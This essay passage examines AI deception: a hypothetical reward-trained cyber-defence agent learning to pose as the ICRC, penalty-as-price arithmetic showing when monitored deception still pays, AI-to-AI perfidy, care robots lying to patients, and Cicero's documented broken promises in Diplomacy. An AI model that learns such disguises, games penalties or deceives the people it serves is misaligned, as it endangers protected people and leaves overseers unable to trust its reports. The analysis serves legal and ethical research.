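Separate rules forbid the misuse of particular emblems, even when it harms nobody. Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross and red crescent, and of other signs and signals that the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol provide for. A drone that copied a medical aircraft's official radio signal would therefore fall under the same ban as one with a red cross on its wings. The article also bans unauthorised use of the UN emblem. Article 39 bans the use of neutral states' flags, insignia and uniforms, and limits the use of the enemy's.

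### Why the law protects some signals

White, Kwik and Velenczei explain that these rules protect the signals that make restraint possible. Soldiers who have stopped believing in white flags are likely to shoot people who are really surrendering. The rules do not treat deceiving an enemy as wrong in itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how few abuses it might take. Suppose that 50 real ambulances work along a front, and that soldiers start firing at ambulances once they think more than one in ten carries weapons. Five false ambulances bring the share to 9 per cent, and the soldiers let all 55 pass. A sixth brings it to almost 11 per cent, and the soldiers then fire on the real ambulances too, although this is still unlawful. Too many bluffs had the same effect in the earlier robot example, but the loss there fell on the deceiver's own side, while here it falls on wounded people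 and medics, possibly on both sides.

### An agent that finds the red cross by itself

An army that trains software to defend its networks could break the emblem rules without meaning to. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese describe how this might happen in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war. Their example is a cyber-defence agent, a program that detects attacks and chooses the response itself. The agent's developers reward it for reducing the number of successful attacks and let it find its own methods.

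Such an agent might notice in its records that attackers target ICRC systems less often than others, or it might read online that the ICRC's status gives protection. Many of these agents can already create decoys that resemble another organisation's systems. Suppose that a network suffers 100 successful attacks during training, 60 of them from attackers who would spare the ICRC. Posing as the ICRC cuts the total to 40, so training reinforces the disguise. The agent benefits from the attackers' respect for the law, since the disguise doesn't stop those who would attack the ICRC anyway.

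Kwik and Wiese base their argument on what such agents can do, and report no case of one doing this. But the step from capability to action isn't large, since a language model already chose its own lures in the tests by Roh and colleagues.

Whether a disguise is lawful depends on what it imitates and what it is used for. The table applies the Protocol's rules, and Kwik and Wiese's reading of them, to a network that only hides and to an attack that kills an enemy soldier.

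| Disguise | Hiding a network, with no harm to anyone | Carrying out a deadly attack |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross or red crescent | Prohibited | Prohibited, and perfidy |
| United Nations | Prohibited without UN authorisation | Prohibited, and perfidy |
| Neutral state's emblem | Prohibited | Prohibited, and perfidy |
| Civilian business | Apparently permitted | Prohibited as perfidy |
| Enemy's own emblem | Disputed | Prohibited by Article 39 |
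| Decoy military server | Permitted | Permitted as a ruse |

The dispute about enemy emblems is over when their use is banned. On the narrow view, it is banned only in support of an attack. On the broad view, which follows the wording of Article 39, it is also banned when meant to shield or favour military operations. It is also unclear what counts as an emblem online. A red cross copied onto a fake website clearly does, but lawyers disagree about domain names, internet addresses and metadata.

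### Does it matter that nobody intended it?

The agent's use of the red cross is not perfidy as long as the network only defends itself, because nobody is killed or captured. Kwik and Wiese's initial assessment is that, under Article 38, it makes no difference whether the operators intended or foresaw the misuse. They cite a legal commentary that finds a breach whether or not the deception succeeds, but that doesn't settle whether the user must know about the misuse.

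The text of the Protocol gives their conclusion better support. Article 38 prohibits "improper use" of the red cross without mentioning intent, but for other recognised emblems, such as the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property, it prohibits only deliberate misuse. This contrast suggests that an army is responsible if its software misuses the red cross on its own, but perhaps not if the software does the same with the cultural-property emblem.

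The law is harder to apply when a system learns a disguise that leads to deaths, because perfidy requires an intent to betray. White, Kwik and Velenczei analyse only deception that designers or operators intend, and leave open what standard of foreseeability or recklessness should apply when a system discovers such tactics itself. They also expect that a state might describe a deliberate deception as an unforeseen product of learning, and that investigators would probably need access to the system to refute this.

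That excuse should become less convincing over time. Now that lawyers have publicly described the risk, a developer who doesn't test for it can hardly call it unforeseeable. A commander who sees the disguise in the logs and leaves the system running is arguably responsible for it.

### Testing and legal review

Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This is simple for an inflatable tank, because reviewers can see the whole deception, but a learning system may not yet have developed its disguise when they examine it. They would need to know which signals the system can send and what it is rewarded for, and to review it again after further training.

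Testing may miss the problem if every simulated attacker ignores the red cross, because posing as the ICRC then gives the agent no advantage. The agent might use the disguise only against an enemy that obeys the law. Testers therefore need to include some simulated attackers that spare protected sites. They also need to switch learning off during the test, or the test may teach the agent to use the disguise.

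Results against one kind of opponent may also not hold against another. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) reports that a trained defender performed acceptably against an attacker that followed known techniques, but did significantly worse when the researchers varied the attacker's behaviour. The experiment tested network defence, not compliance with the law, but a test of compliance would face the same difficulty.

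### When one machine deceives another

White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a surveillance system that detects a convoy at dusk. The vehicles send humanitarian transponder codes, move like a medical evacuation and match entries in a protected registry. The system classifies them as medical and a second system holds its fire, without any human looking at the convoy and believing it was medical. The vehicles, which are uncrewed carriers, then release attack drones that kill soldiers.

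The term "AI-to-AI perfidy" describes deception in which one side simulates a protected cue, targets how the other side's AI recognises such cues, induces that AI to comply with the law, and exploits its compliance to harm people. The intent belongs to the humans who designed or directed the deception.

Article 37 is difficult to apply to AI because it refers to "confidence" and belief. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), Velenczei argued that perfidy requires a target capable of subjective reliance, which AI is not. An AI weapon that holds its fire for a white flag is only following its program, so a fighter who abuses the flag to attack it may not be committing perfidy. The problem largely disappears if a human operates the weapon remotely, because the human can be deceived. She acknowledged an emerging debate about whether the law should treat a machine's decisions as a form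 of belief.

In the 2026 article, she and her co-authors take the opposite view and judge reliance by function. They argue that a system relies on a signal if the signal causes it to classify a target as protected and therefore withhold an otherwise lawful attack. Their main argument is what they call a "compliance paradox". The more carefully an army trains its systems to respect protected status, the more easily an enemy can exploit them by faking that status. If the law allowed such deception, armies would have an incentive to make their systems ignore protective signals, which would put real medical convoys in greater danger.

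When deception is deliberate, the functional reading is more persuasive. It also fits the treaty's words better than it may seem, because the deceiver usually betrays a human's confidence. For example, a commander who instructed a machine to spare ambulances trusted that medical signals would be genuine. *Internet Attacks*, an early paper on information warfare, already classified it as perfidy to manipulate enemy information systems into identifying American military targets as neutral. A criminal court might be more cautious about this reading than a military lawyer, because courts tend to read the definitions of crimes narrowly.

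This dispute matters most when the deceiver uses no recognised signal, because faking a protected emblem or signal breaches Article 38 whether it deceives a person, a machine or nobody. For example, a convoy might broadcast what sounds to people like random noise but leads the enemy's software to classify the convoy as medical. White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat this as perfidy if the attacker engineered the noise for that purpose and then exploited the result. It might be lawful on the reading that perfidy requires deceiving a human mind.

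Other tricks on software are ordinary camouflage. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, Kwik describes a T-shirt with a pattern that hides its wearer from an AI's vision. The wearer claims no legal protection, because the software detects nobody. A pattern could also make a weapon misidentify its target, and in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* Kwik considers who then controls the weapon.

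White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that machines are vulnerable to this kind of deception because they are consistent, even though they feel no pity for the wounded. An enemy can probe a system that always follows the same rule until it finds an input that works, then use that input against a whole fleet.

### Can engineers build in the ban?

Kwik and Wiese suggest training the agent further on which domains, signs and internet addresses it must not imitate. They admit that this is technically difficult, partly because the agent could take so many actions in so many situations.

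A developer could also subtract points for each prohibited disguise, but an agent may treat the penalty as a price. If a disguise saves *B* points and a monitor detects it with probability *p* and deducts *L*, the disguise still pays on average whenever

*pL* < *B*.

In the earlier example, posing as the ICRC prevented 60 attacks. If the system earns one point per prevented attack, a penalty of 100 points outweighs the reward if the monitor catches every case, but not if it catches only half.

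A filter that checks each signal before it goes out is safer, because it blocks any forbidden signal it detects, however large the reward for sending it. Emblems are among the easier things to detect. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard image-recognition program finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. That program was meant to help prevent attacks on the hospital, but a swarm's owner could use similar software to check what the swarm is about to display.

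Such a filter would still miss many unlawful deceptions. Civilians wear no common emblem, so a list of banned signs cannot stop a robot from posing as a delivery van. A civilian disguise may be lawful for hiding but unlawful for attacking, so the filter would have to predict what the swarm will do next. One drone might send the false signal and another attack, and a filter that checks each drone separately could pass both. Training might also steer the swarm towards signals that the enemy's software classifies as medical but the filter does not.

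The outcome of a deception may not reveal which kind it was. If an enemy weapon holds its fire against a swarm, its software may have registered an empty road or an ambulance instead. Appearing as an empty road would be camouflage and appearing as an ambulance could lead to perfidy, but a swarm rewarded for survival gets the same score for both. The swarm's commanders may not know which occurred unless they can examine the enemy's software.

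Protected organisations can make their own signals harder to fake. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem backed by certificates, which NATO's cyber-defence centre included in an exercise, and Kwik and Wiese think an agent is extremely unlikely to forge it. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) looks for an emblem that autonomous weapons' sensors could recognise. But it notes that protected facilities in Kunduz in 2015 and al-Atareb in 2021 were attacked even though the parties had received their coordinates. Certificates also don't help a soldier who wants to surrender, and an army that honoured only certified emblems would endanger any clinic without the equipment.

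A list of permitted deceptions would be more reliable than a list of banned ones. People could approve a set of decoys, routes and false radio signals, and the swarm could choose when and where to use them. The swarm could not invent new signals, though that ability was part of what interested Roff. The network tests suggest that the loss may be small, since lures invented during an attack brought no clear improvement. Reviewers would still have to check combinations of deception and attack, because an approved decoy could be unlawful in a particular attack.

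### The UN talks of 2026

The 2026 UN talks on autonomous weapons apparently did not deal with perfidy. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, mentions neither perfidy nor protected emblems, but it requires weapons to comply with the law of war generally, which includes the rules on both. It also calls for legal reviews, realistic simulations and a new review after major modifications. Another provision would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters through real-time machine learning without human intervention, though it's unclear whether a new disguise would count as one of these changes.

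In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that these weapons might attack soldiers who are surrendering, but does not discuss machines that fake surrender. The Group adopted its report in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text, and that the final version dropped all four properties and references to design and development. Reviewers would need much of what was dropped to find a ruse that a system had taught itself.

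The report's definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A decoy swarm or cyber-defence agent that attacks nothing seems to fall outside it. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition may also be very broad, because it could include any sensor or program that can feed information to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review these components under Article 36, but he finds it unclear whether they intended this. If they did, the software that recognises medical convoys could need its own review.

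Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. So until at least 2028, lawyers will probably have to judge deception learned by AI systems under rules that states wrote in 1977 for human deceivers.

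## When may a machine deceive the person it serves?

A rescue robot might tell a trapped man that his injuries are slight, because the truth might make him panic while people dig him out. The lie is meant to help him. Wagner and Arkin's robot deceived only when its interests conflicted with those of the mark, the one being deceived, but here the robot and the man share the goal of his survival.

### Sorting deceptions by who gains

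Shim (2013) proposed a way to classify robot deception in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (human-robot interaction). According to *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), Shim and Arkin's taxonomy depends on whether the target is human, whether the robot or the target benefits, and whether the robot deceives through its appearance or its behaviour. A camouflaged robot, for example, uses its appearance to deceive for its own benefit. A robot can also deceive through its behaviour to benefit a patient, such as by looking pleased at her wrong answer to keep her spirits up.

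Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, argue that social robots should deceive people only for the deceived person's benefit, and they give examples of such deception already in use. Doctors prescribe placebos. A German nursing home has a fake bus stop outside, where residents with Alzheimer's disease who set off for home can wait safely. Rescuers sometimes play down a victim's injuries. One robotic therapy system shows patients less force than they are exerting, so they push harder.

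The taxonomy includes only two possible beneficiaries, the robot and its target, but a care robot often also has a principal, such as the care home that bought it. A resident who believes a comforting lie may need less of the staff's time. The robot could therefore be telling her the lie because it saves staff time, even if the lie is also kind to her.

### Does the mark really gain?

Shim and Arkin tested a well-meant deception on 34 people aged 58 to 95. Participants sorted pills into weekly boxes while answering ten memory questions. For each question, they heard a string of letters and had to name the third from the end. After each answer, a small humanoid robot made a happy or a sad gesture. For half of the participants, the gesture always matched whether the answer was right. For the others, the robot began to respond to wrong answers with happy gestures after the participant had made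 more than two mistakes, and it did this about twice per person.

The deceived group reported significantly less frustration, time pressure and effort, but they got fewer questions right on average, 5.3 compared with 6.6 in the honest group. Shim and Arkin report that this difference was not significant. However, the variation in scores they report is so small that a gap this large should have been significant, so the deceived group may really have done worse. Shim and Arkin take the lower effort as a sign that people were more engaged, but people might also try less hard when a robot congratulates them on their mistakes.

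The lie therefore seems to have made the task more pleasant without improving performance. That could be worthwhile if the task is meant to keep an old person company, but not if it is meant to train her memory.

Participants also rated the robot's feedback as more trustworthy than feedback from a screen that turned green or red (4.4 against 4.0 out of 5), and one described "a sense of wanting to please the robot". A robot may therefore be better than a screen at both encouraging and misleading people.

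### A lie for the greater good

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) includes a story, written for a survey, that is also a useful test of the main ethical positions. Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, and a robot helps her around the house. She asks it when her husband, Steven, will be home. Steven died about three years ago, but she can't remember this, and hearing about it might bring back painful memories. If the robot ignores her, she will probably ask again. It tells her that he will be home soon.

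Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argued in 2017 that social robots need to be able to deceive. As Danaher (2020) explains in *Robot Betrayal*, they start from the norms of conversation, which usually require people to be truthful, informative and relevant. A speaker deceives by breaking these norms for an ulterior purpose. The deception is acceptable if that purpose serves a greater good, as when someone lies to Nazi officials to protect Jews hidden in the basement. On this view, sparing Maria fresh grief could justify the robot's answer.

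Isaac and Bridewell also count smooth social life as a good. People flatter one another and keep some opinions to themselves, and a robot that never did either might be hard to live with. But this permits a wide range of deception, because manufacturers also want their robots to be likeable and could describe almost any flattery as good for the user.

Someone also has to tell good ends from bad ones. *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) notes that Isaac and Bridewell expect the machine itself to do this. Danaher suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano secretly writes Christian's letters and Roxane falls in love with the man who wrote them. Maria might hear exactly the same answer from her robot if a care home had set it to say whatever ended a conversation soonest.

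### Trust and autonomy

Kim, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, judge a lie by whether the speaker has invited the listener's trust. In their example, a used-car dealer who says he can't go below $24,500 may be lying, but buyers expect this and don't rely on it, so he betrays no trust. If he lies about whether a mechanic has certified the airbags, he does betray trust, because buyers reasonably rely on what dealers tell them about safety.

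They express the idea in an economic model. Suppose an AI seller exaggerates by an amount *b*, and each unit of exaggeration raises the buyer's estimate by *w*. If she ignores the AI, *w* is 0, and if she relies on nothing else, *w* is 1. Exaggerating also costs the company something, for instance in reputation. The company gains by exaggerating a little more until the cost of the last unit, *C*′(*b*), equals what it adds:

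*C*′(*b*) = *w*.

If buyers know how much the AI exaggerates, they allow for it and are not misled. But if they expect chatbots to be more honest than salespeople, they don't allow for enough exaggeration and pay too much. Kim and colleagues therefore want surveys of what people expect from negotiating machines. They expect the results to vary between countries, and suggest that an AI in the United States, but not in Scandinavia, could permissibly lie about the lowest price it would accept.

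The trust test works well for haggling, but it rules out most of the comforting lies a care robot might tell. A lie can calm Maria only if she trusts her robot, and if the robot has invited that trust, the lie breaches it. Anyone defending the lie must argue either that Maria can no longer give the relevant kind of trust or that another consideration outweighs the breach.

In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) is concerned with users who know little about robots and tend to overestimate them, such as elderly people who talk to a conversational system. He analyzes the patient's trust and autonomy, and how deceptive communication erodes trust, to derive four criteria that a deception must meet to be permissible. He adds that deceiving the user is sometimes morally indicated as well as permissible.

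Autonomy can count both for and against the same deception. A therapy robot that understates a patient's effort gets her to work harder than she has chosen to, which interferes with her decision. But if the exercise lets her dress herself again, she regains many choices. The robot could often avoid the conflict by asking her beforehand whether she would like it to understate her effort now and then. Maria's case is harder, because the lie gives her comfort but no new choices.

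### Does it matter what the lie is about?

Danaher divides deception by robots into three kinds. In *external state deception*, the robot misleads someone about the world, as Maria's does. In *superficial state deception*, it seems to have a feeling or ability it lacks. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals an ability it has, for instance by turning its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

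He thinks lies about the world raise no special problem, since the same rules should apply to robots and people. If a nurse may tell Maria that Steven will be home soon, so may the robot. *Knowledge Isn't Power* questions this. People may assume that a robot looks up its facts online and is less likely to be wrong than someone relying on memory. They might then believe the robot more readily than the nurse, so the same lie could mislead them more.

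Danaher argues that superficial states are usually not deceptive at all. People can't observe each other's feelings directly, so they judge them by behaviour. In his view, whether something has flesh or a brain should not override consistent evidence from behaviour, so a robot that consistently acts as though it cares for someone gives that person good reason to treat the care as real. He quotes Sherry Turkle, a critic of companion robots, who holds instead that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

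Another story by Rosero and colleagues shows how Danaher's view might work in practice. A robot helping a shop worker carry a couch says it will be sore tomorrow. Danaher would compare the complaint with the rest of the robot's behaviour and call it deceptive if the robot never rests or avoids heavy loads. But a manufacturer could program the robot to limp convincingly for a week. On Danaher's view this would make the complaint more credible, while Turkle would presumably see a more elaborate fake. Danaher's argument is least convincing here, because behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling when a company has chosen it to persuade people.

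Danaher objects most strongly to deception about hidden states, and he describes concealing a capacity as a form of betrayal. He uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something from a stranger, and thick ones, such as friendship. Thick relations rest on shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry a duty of loyalty. A companion robot laughs with its owner, helps her and remembers their time together, so she comes to trust it as she would a friend. If it is secretly recording her for a company, it exploits that relationship.

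He accepts that a greater good could in principle excuse such concealment, but thinks other interests should not easily override the duty of loyalty in a close relationship. He thinks the robot owes this duty to the person who lives with it, not to its manufacturer. The case against hidden states is weaker for a robot that makes coffee in a café, because nobody has much of a relationship with it.

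### Harm without bad intent

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, judge deception by its effects on individuals and society, whatever the deceiver intended. They are responding to Tom Sorell and Heather Draper's view that deception by robots is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate people for his own ends. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that people can be deceived without anyone intending it. Some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their bed for it, although the manufacturer was only making a toy.

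Sharkey and Sharkey describe two main dangers. The first is that people may believe a robot cares about them, and then confide in it or neglect their human friends. Relatives may also visit less often because they think the robot is company enough. The second is that people overestimate what a robot understands and leave it in charge of children or frail adults. In Maria's case, Sharkey and Sharkey would presumably want to know whether the lie calms her or leaves her waiting at the window all evening.

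This approach covers unintended harm, but the evidence is thin. Sharkey and Sharkey admit that the risks to children are speculative, because raising a child among robots to test them would be unethical. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* reports a field study in which older adults met a robot that displayed mild emotions. Only 21 per cent thought the robot deceptive, and all of those scored medium or high on attachment to it, so noticing the pretence did not prevent attachment. The effects were small, but the researchers had deliberately kept the deception mild.

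The harm test also works poorly for secrets that do no damage. Suppose a companion robot secretly films its owner for years and nobody ever looks at the recordings. She has lost nothing she would notice, yet most people would say the robot's maker has wronged her. Danaher's account explains this better. Sharkey and Sharkey's account is more useful for toys and dolls that mislead by accident, because there may be no betrayal.

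### The paternalism objection

Deceiving a person for her own good means deciding for her what she should know. The objection is that an adult is entitled to run her own life, and a well-meant falsehood takes some of that control away from her. *Knowledge Isn't Power* similarly argues that a robot that conceals its dangers denies people the information they need to consent to dealing with it. Sharkey and Sharkey report that Robert Sparrow goes further, arguing that people have a duty to see the world as it is. On his view, even a happy imaginary friendship with a robot would be wrong.

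A person deceived by a machine also has less chance to correct its mistakes, because they don't know the machine's actual assessment. If the rescue robot plays down a broken leg, the man may try to stand on it. Arkin's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018) discusses both panicking victims and people with dementia, and asks whether good intentions are enough to justify giving a robot the ability to deceive at all. Arkin leaves the question open, and is also concerned about how anyone could ensure that a robot used this ability only where its builders intended.

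One reply is that some people have less autonomy to override. Maria cannot remember that her husband has died, so telling her the truth each evening might make her grieve again without leaving her any better informed. This argument is strong in late-stage dementia, but it doesn't apply to someone in the early stages, whose memory may be good one day and poor the next, and the robot would have to recognise the difference.

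People can also agree to be deceived. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) describes a robot that, like some ice cream vendors, teases people by repeatedly pretending to hand over a cone. The routine is obviously a performance and always ends with the handover. A person with a recent dementia diagnosis could record whether she would want comforting lies later. Her wishes might change by then, but the record is better evidence than a carer's guess.

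In an emergency, a robot can keep its deception brief and explain it afterwards. The person it rescued can then object, and if most survivors objected, the robot's owners would have a reason to stop the practice. None of this would excuse a robot butler that flatters a healthy adult about her coat, unless she has asked it to.

A robot may also have a truthful alternative. Isaac and Bridewell give the example of a friend who asks for an opinion of his poem and hears "you must have put a lot of work into it". They consider this an evasion within the normal rules of conversation. Maria's robot could ask her how she and Steven met. This might not always work, but the robot should try it first because it carries less risk if the robot has misjudged her. In their story, Rosero and colleagues rule out ignoring Maria and calling her doctor each time, but they don't mention changing the subject.

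### What people accept

Rosero and colleagues asked almost 500 people online about Maria's robot, the shop robot and a third that cleans a holiday home and secretly films a guest. Each person read about only one robot. The next table gives the results.

| | Lie to Maria | Secret filming | Feigned soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher's kind | External state | Hidden state | Superficial state |
| Average approval (−100 to +100) | +22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
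| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Called it unjustifiable | 10 of 169 | 58 of 161 | 38 of 166 |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned soreness. Evidently they don't condemn a behaviour just because they consider it deceptive. Those who defended the lie mostly said that it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. Opinions of the lie varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points.

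In the filming story, about 80 per cent of participants said someone besides the robot had been deceptive, and most of them named the owner or manager of the house. Only about a fifth said this in Maria's story. A press release by Brewer Gillham (2024), *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, states that most participants called the filming unjustifiable, but in the paper only 58 of 161 (36 per cent) did.

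These results seem to support Danaher's view that deception about hidden states is the worst kind, and to contradict his view that deception about superficial states is mostly harmless. But the study used only one story for each kind, and the stories also differed in who gained. Maria was supposed to benefit from the lie, while the filming probably served the owner of the house and the feigned soreness served a research project on relationships at work. People may have been judging who benefited as well as, or instead of, what the deception was about. Separating the two would take more stories, such as one in which a hidden camera protects a patient from falls.

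Sarkadi, Mei and Awad studied deception on someone else's behalf. They recruited 810 people in the United States, of whom 424 passed the attention checks. Each participant read five stories, one each about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company spokesperson and a government spokesperson. The deceiver was a human in some versions and an AI in others. Some participants read about deception in their own favour, and others about deception at their expense.

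An AI acting as a marketing expert noticed that many people think a quarter is more than a third. It used this to make its company's offer look better than a competitor's, without ever saying anything false.

Across the five contexts combined, people judged AI and human deceivers almost identically. The estimated difference in moral permissibility was 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard error of 0.18. Whether the participant gained from the deception or was its target also made no significant difference. However, participants assigned the beneficiary about half a point less responsibility when an AI did the deceiving. Companies might therefore escape some blame by using AI to deceive.

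In all five contexts the deception served someone other than the person deceived, so the study offers little evidence about lies meant to help that person. Because Sarkadi and colleagues analysed the contexts together, it also doesn't show which jobs people think call for deception. Shim and Arkin asked their 34 older participants more directly whether a robot may hide or misrepresent information if this helps humans. Agreement scored 3.2 out of 5, close to "undecided", and rose slightly when the researchers named a specific context.

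### Why acceptance is not justification

Surveys measure people's actual attitudes, which Danaher points out may not be the ones they should have. He was responding to studies in which people judged robots more by consequences, and less by rules, than they judged humans. Those studies mostly concerned emergencies in which a robot must sacrifice one person to save several, a situation very different from a companion lying to its owner.

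Survey participants are also rarely the people who would be deceived. Rosero and colleagues' participants averaged 37 years old, and none had to live with Maria's robot. They also knew from the story that Steven was dead and that Maria could not remember it, but a real robot may be wrong about either.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that lay users seem open to a machine lying to its human teammates if the lie is guaranteed to help the team. In practice, no designer can guarantee this. The book suggests that people may judge a machine more harshly for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest mistake, so users who approve of such lies in advance may change their minds after one fails.

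Surveys can still provide evidence for an ethical argument. By Kim and colleagues' test, a lie is wrong if it betrays trust that the listener had reason to give, and whether it does so depends partly on what people expect. Asking patients whether they expect a care robot to tell them the truth would therefore be more useful than asking the public whether it approves of a lie.

### Current rules

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them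 or to others.

The lie to Maria probably falls below this threshold, since it is hard to name a harmful decision it causes. A companion robot that feigned affection to talk a lonely owner out of her savings would probably exceed it. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age or disability. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that a provider need not intend the harm, which is close to Sharkey and Sharkey's position. They also leave room for medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows the law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent.

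The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the decoys and swarms in earlier sections would be exempt. It also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, an exemption that probably covers experiments like Shim and Arkin's.

Some developers set stricter rules for their own models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it interacts with. This explicitly includes white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, but it should not create a false impression, even with technically true statements. Anthropic's reason is that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people will need to be able to trust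 what these systems tell them.

The rule concerns what Claude sincerely asserts, so it doesn't cover a role-play the user has set up. It also doesn't by itself prevent Claude from designing decoys, such as those Claude Opus 4.8 designed in the network tests by Roh and colleagues.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, made honesty a default in its 2025 editions. Under this default, a model should not mislead the user by saying something untrue or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The Spec also discourages flattery and asks for constructive criticism. Users can override the rule on lying with an explicit instruction, so someone who wants to hear only praise for her poem can ask for it. A patient who agrees in advance to an adjusted display gives a similar kind of consent.

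Neither company makes an exception for lies that benefit the listener. An earlier proposal, *Truthful AI* (2021), defines a lie as a false statement selected for the *speaker's* benefit. Under that definition, a ban on lying might not cover what the robot tells Maria. The robot's statement would still break the proposal's broader truthfulness standard, which says an AI system should avoid stating falsehoods regardless of who benefits.

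A care robot that ran on Claude and followed the constitution could not tell Maria that Steven was on his way, but it could ask her about him. A care home that wanted its robot to tell the lie would have to choose a different model, and Article 5(1)(a) would probably not prevent that.

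## Can a system built to deceive opponents stay honest with its own side?

A care home whose robot tells Maria comforting lies still expects it to report truthfully whether she has eaten. Likewise, an army relies on the drone swarm that sends an enemy false signals to tell its commander where the drones are, how many are left and what they have seen. Training a system to mislead one audience may make it less truthful to another. To be honest with its own side, the system would have to report what its information supports and leave out nothing that would change the commander's decision, even on missions where it misleads the enemy.

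How often it can fail before the deception stops being worthwhile depends on the stakes. If deception saves *B* vehicles per mission, a false report to the commander costs *L* vehicles, and a share *f* of missions produce one, the deception pays only while

*fL* < *B*.

With three vehicles saved and 60 lost, the limit is one mission in 20. Testing could rule out a failure rate that high fairly easily, because a system that failed in one mission in 20 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 59 test missions without a failure. But this assumes that the system behaves in combat as it does in tests, and recent experiments with language models cast doubt on that.

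Even a system with no tendency to deceive its own side has to identify who is asking. An enemy may be using a captured radio, and a friendly unit's credentials may fail. If a swarm gives false answers to enemy queries and misidentifies two in every 100 friendly queries as enemy ones, its own side gets two false answers in 100, however well the swarm was trained to be honest with it. Not answering unidentified callers would be safer than lying to them.

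### Bluffing at cards

The best evidence that an AI's deception can be confined to its opponents comes from poker. *AI Deception*, the 2023 survey by Peter Park and colleagues, describes a hand in which Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed five professional players into folding by making a large bet without the best cards. Its owners have no reason to fear that it will lie to them, because during a game it can only fold, call or bet.

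The bluff itself follows from the payoffs of the game. In a simplified last round, the pot holds *P* and the program bets *b* against one opponent, who beats every bluff and loses to every real hand. By calling, the opponent risks *b* to win *P* + *b*. If a share *q* of the program's bets are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when *q*(*P* + *b*) = (1 − *q*)*b*, which gives

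*q* = *b* / (*P* + 2*b*).

When the bet equals the pot, a third of the bets should be bluffs. Nothing in the calculation involves anyone away from the table.

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, deceives in a similarly confined way. It learned to distract opponents by sending forces to an area when no attack was coming, which is a legal move in the game. A swarm that could choose only flight paths and decoy signals would also be confined, as long as separate software reported to the commander. That software could take positions and battery levels straight from the instruments. This arrangement is not enough when the commander needs a judgement, such as whether the tanks on a road were real, because a learned system would probably have to supply it.

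### Cicero's broken promises

Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate, making and breaking alliances as they compete to conquer territory. Meta wanted Cicero to be largely honest, so it trained the program on a "truthful" subset of its data and to send messages that matched its planned moves.

Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and found many deceptions that Meta's paper had not reported. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England it would defend England there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

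One defence of Cicero is that it changed its plans between messages. Park and colleagues reject this for the North Sea case, because the plot with Germany came before the promise to England. Even if the plan had changed after the promise, England would still have been misled. A message can match the sender's plan when it is sent but no longer match it a minute later, so a rule that only requires messages to match current plans allows a great deal of deception. A similar rule for a military system would have to specify how long a promise must hold and require the system to report any change of plan.

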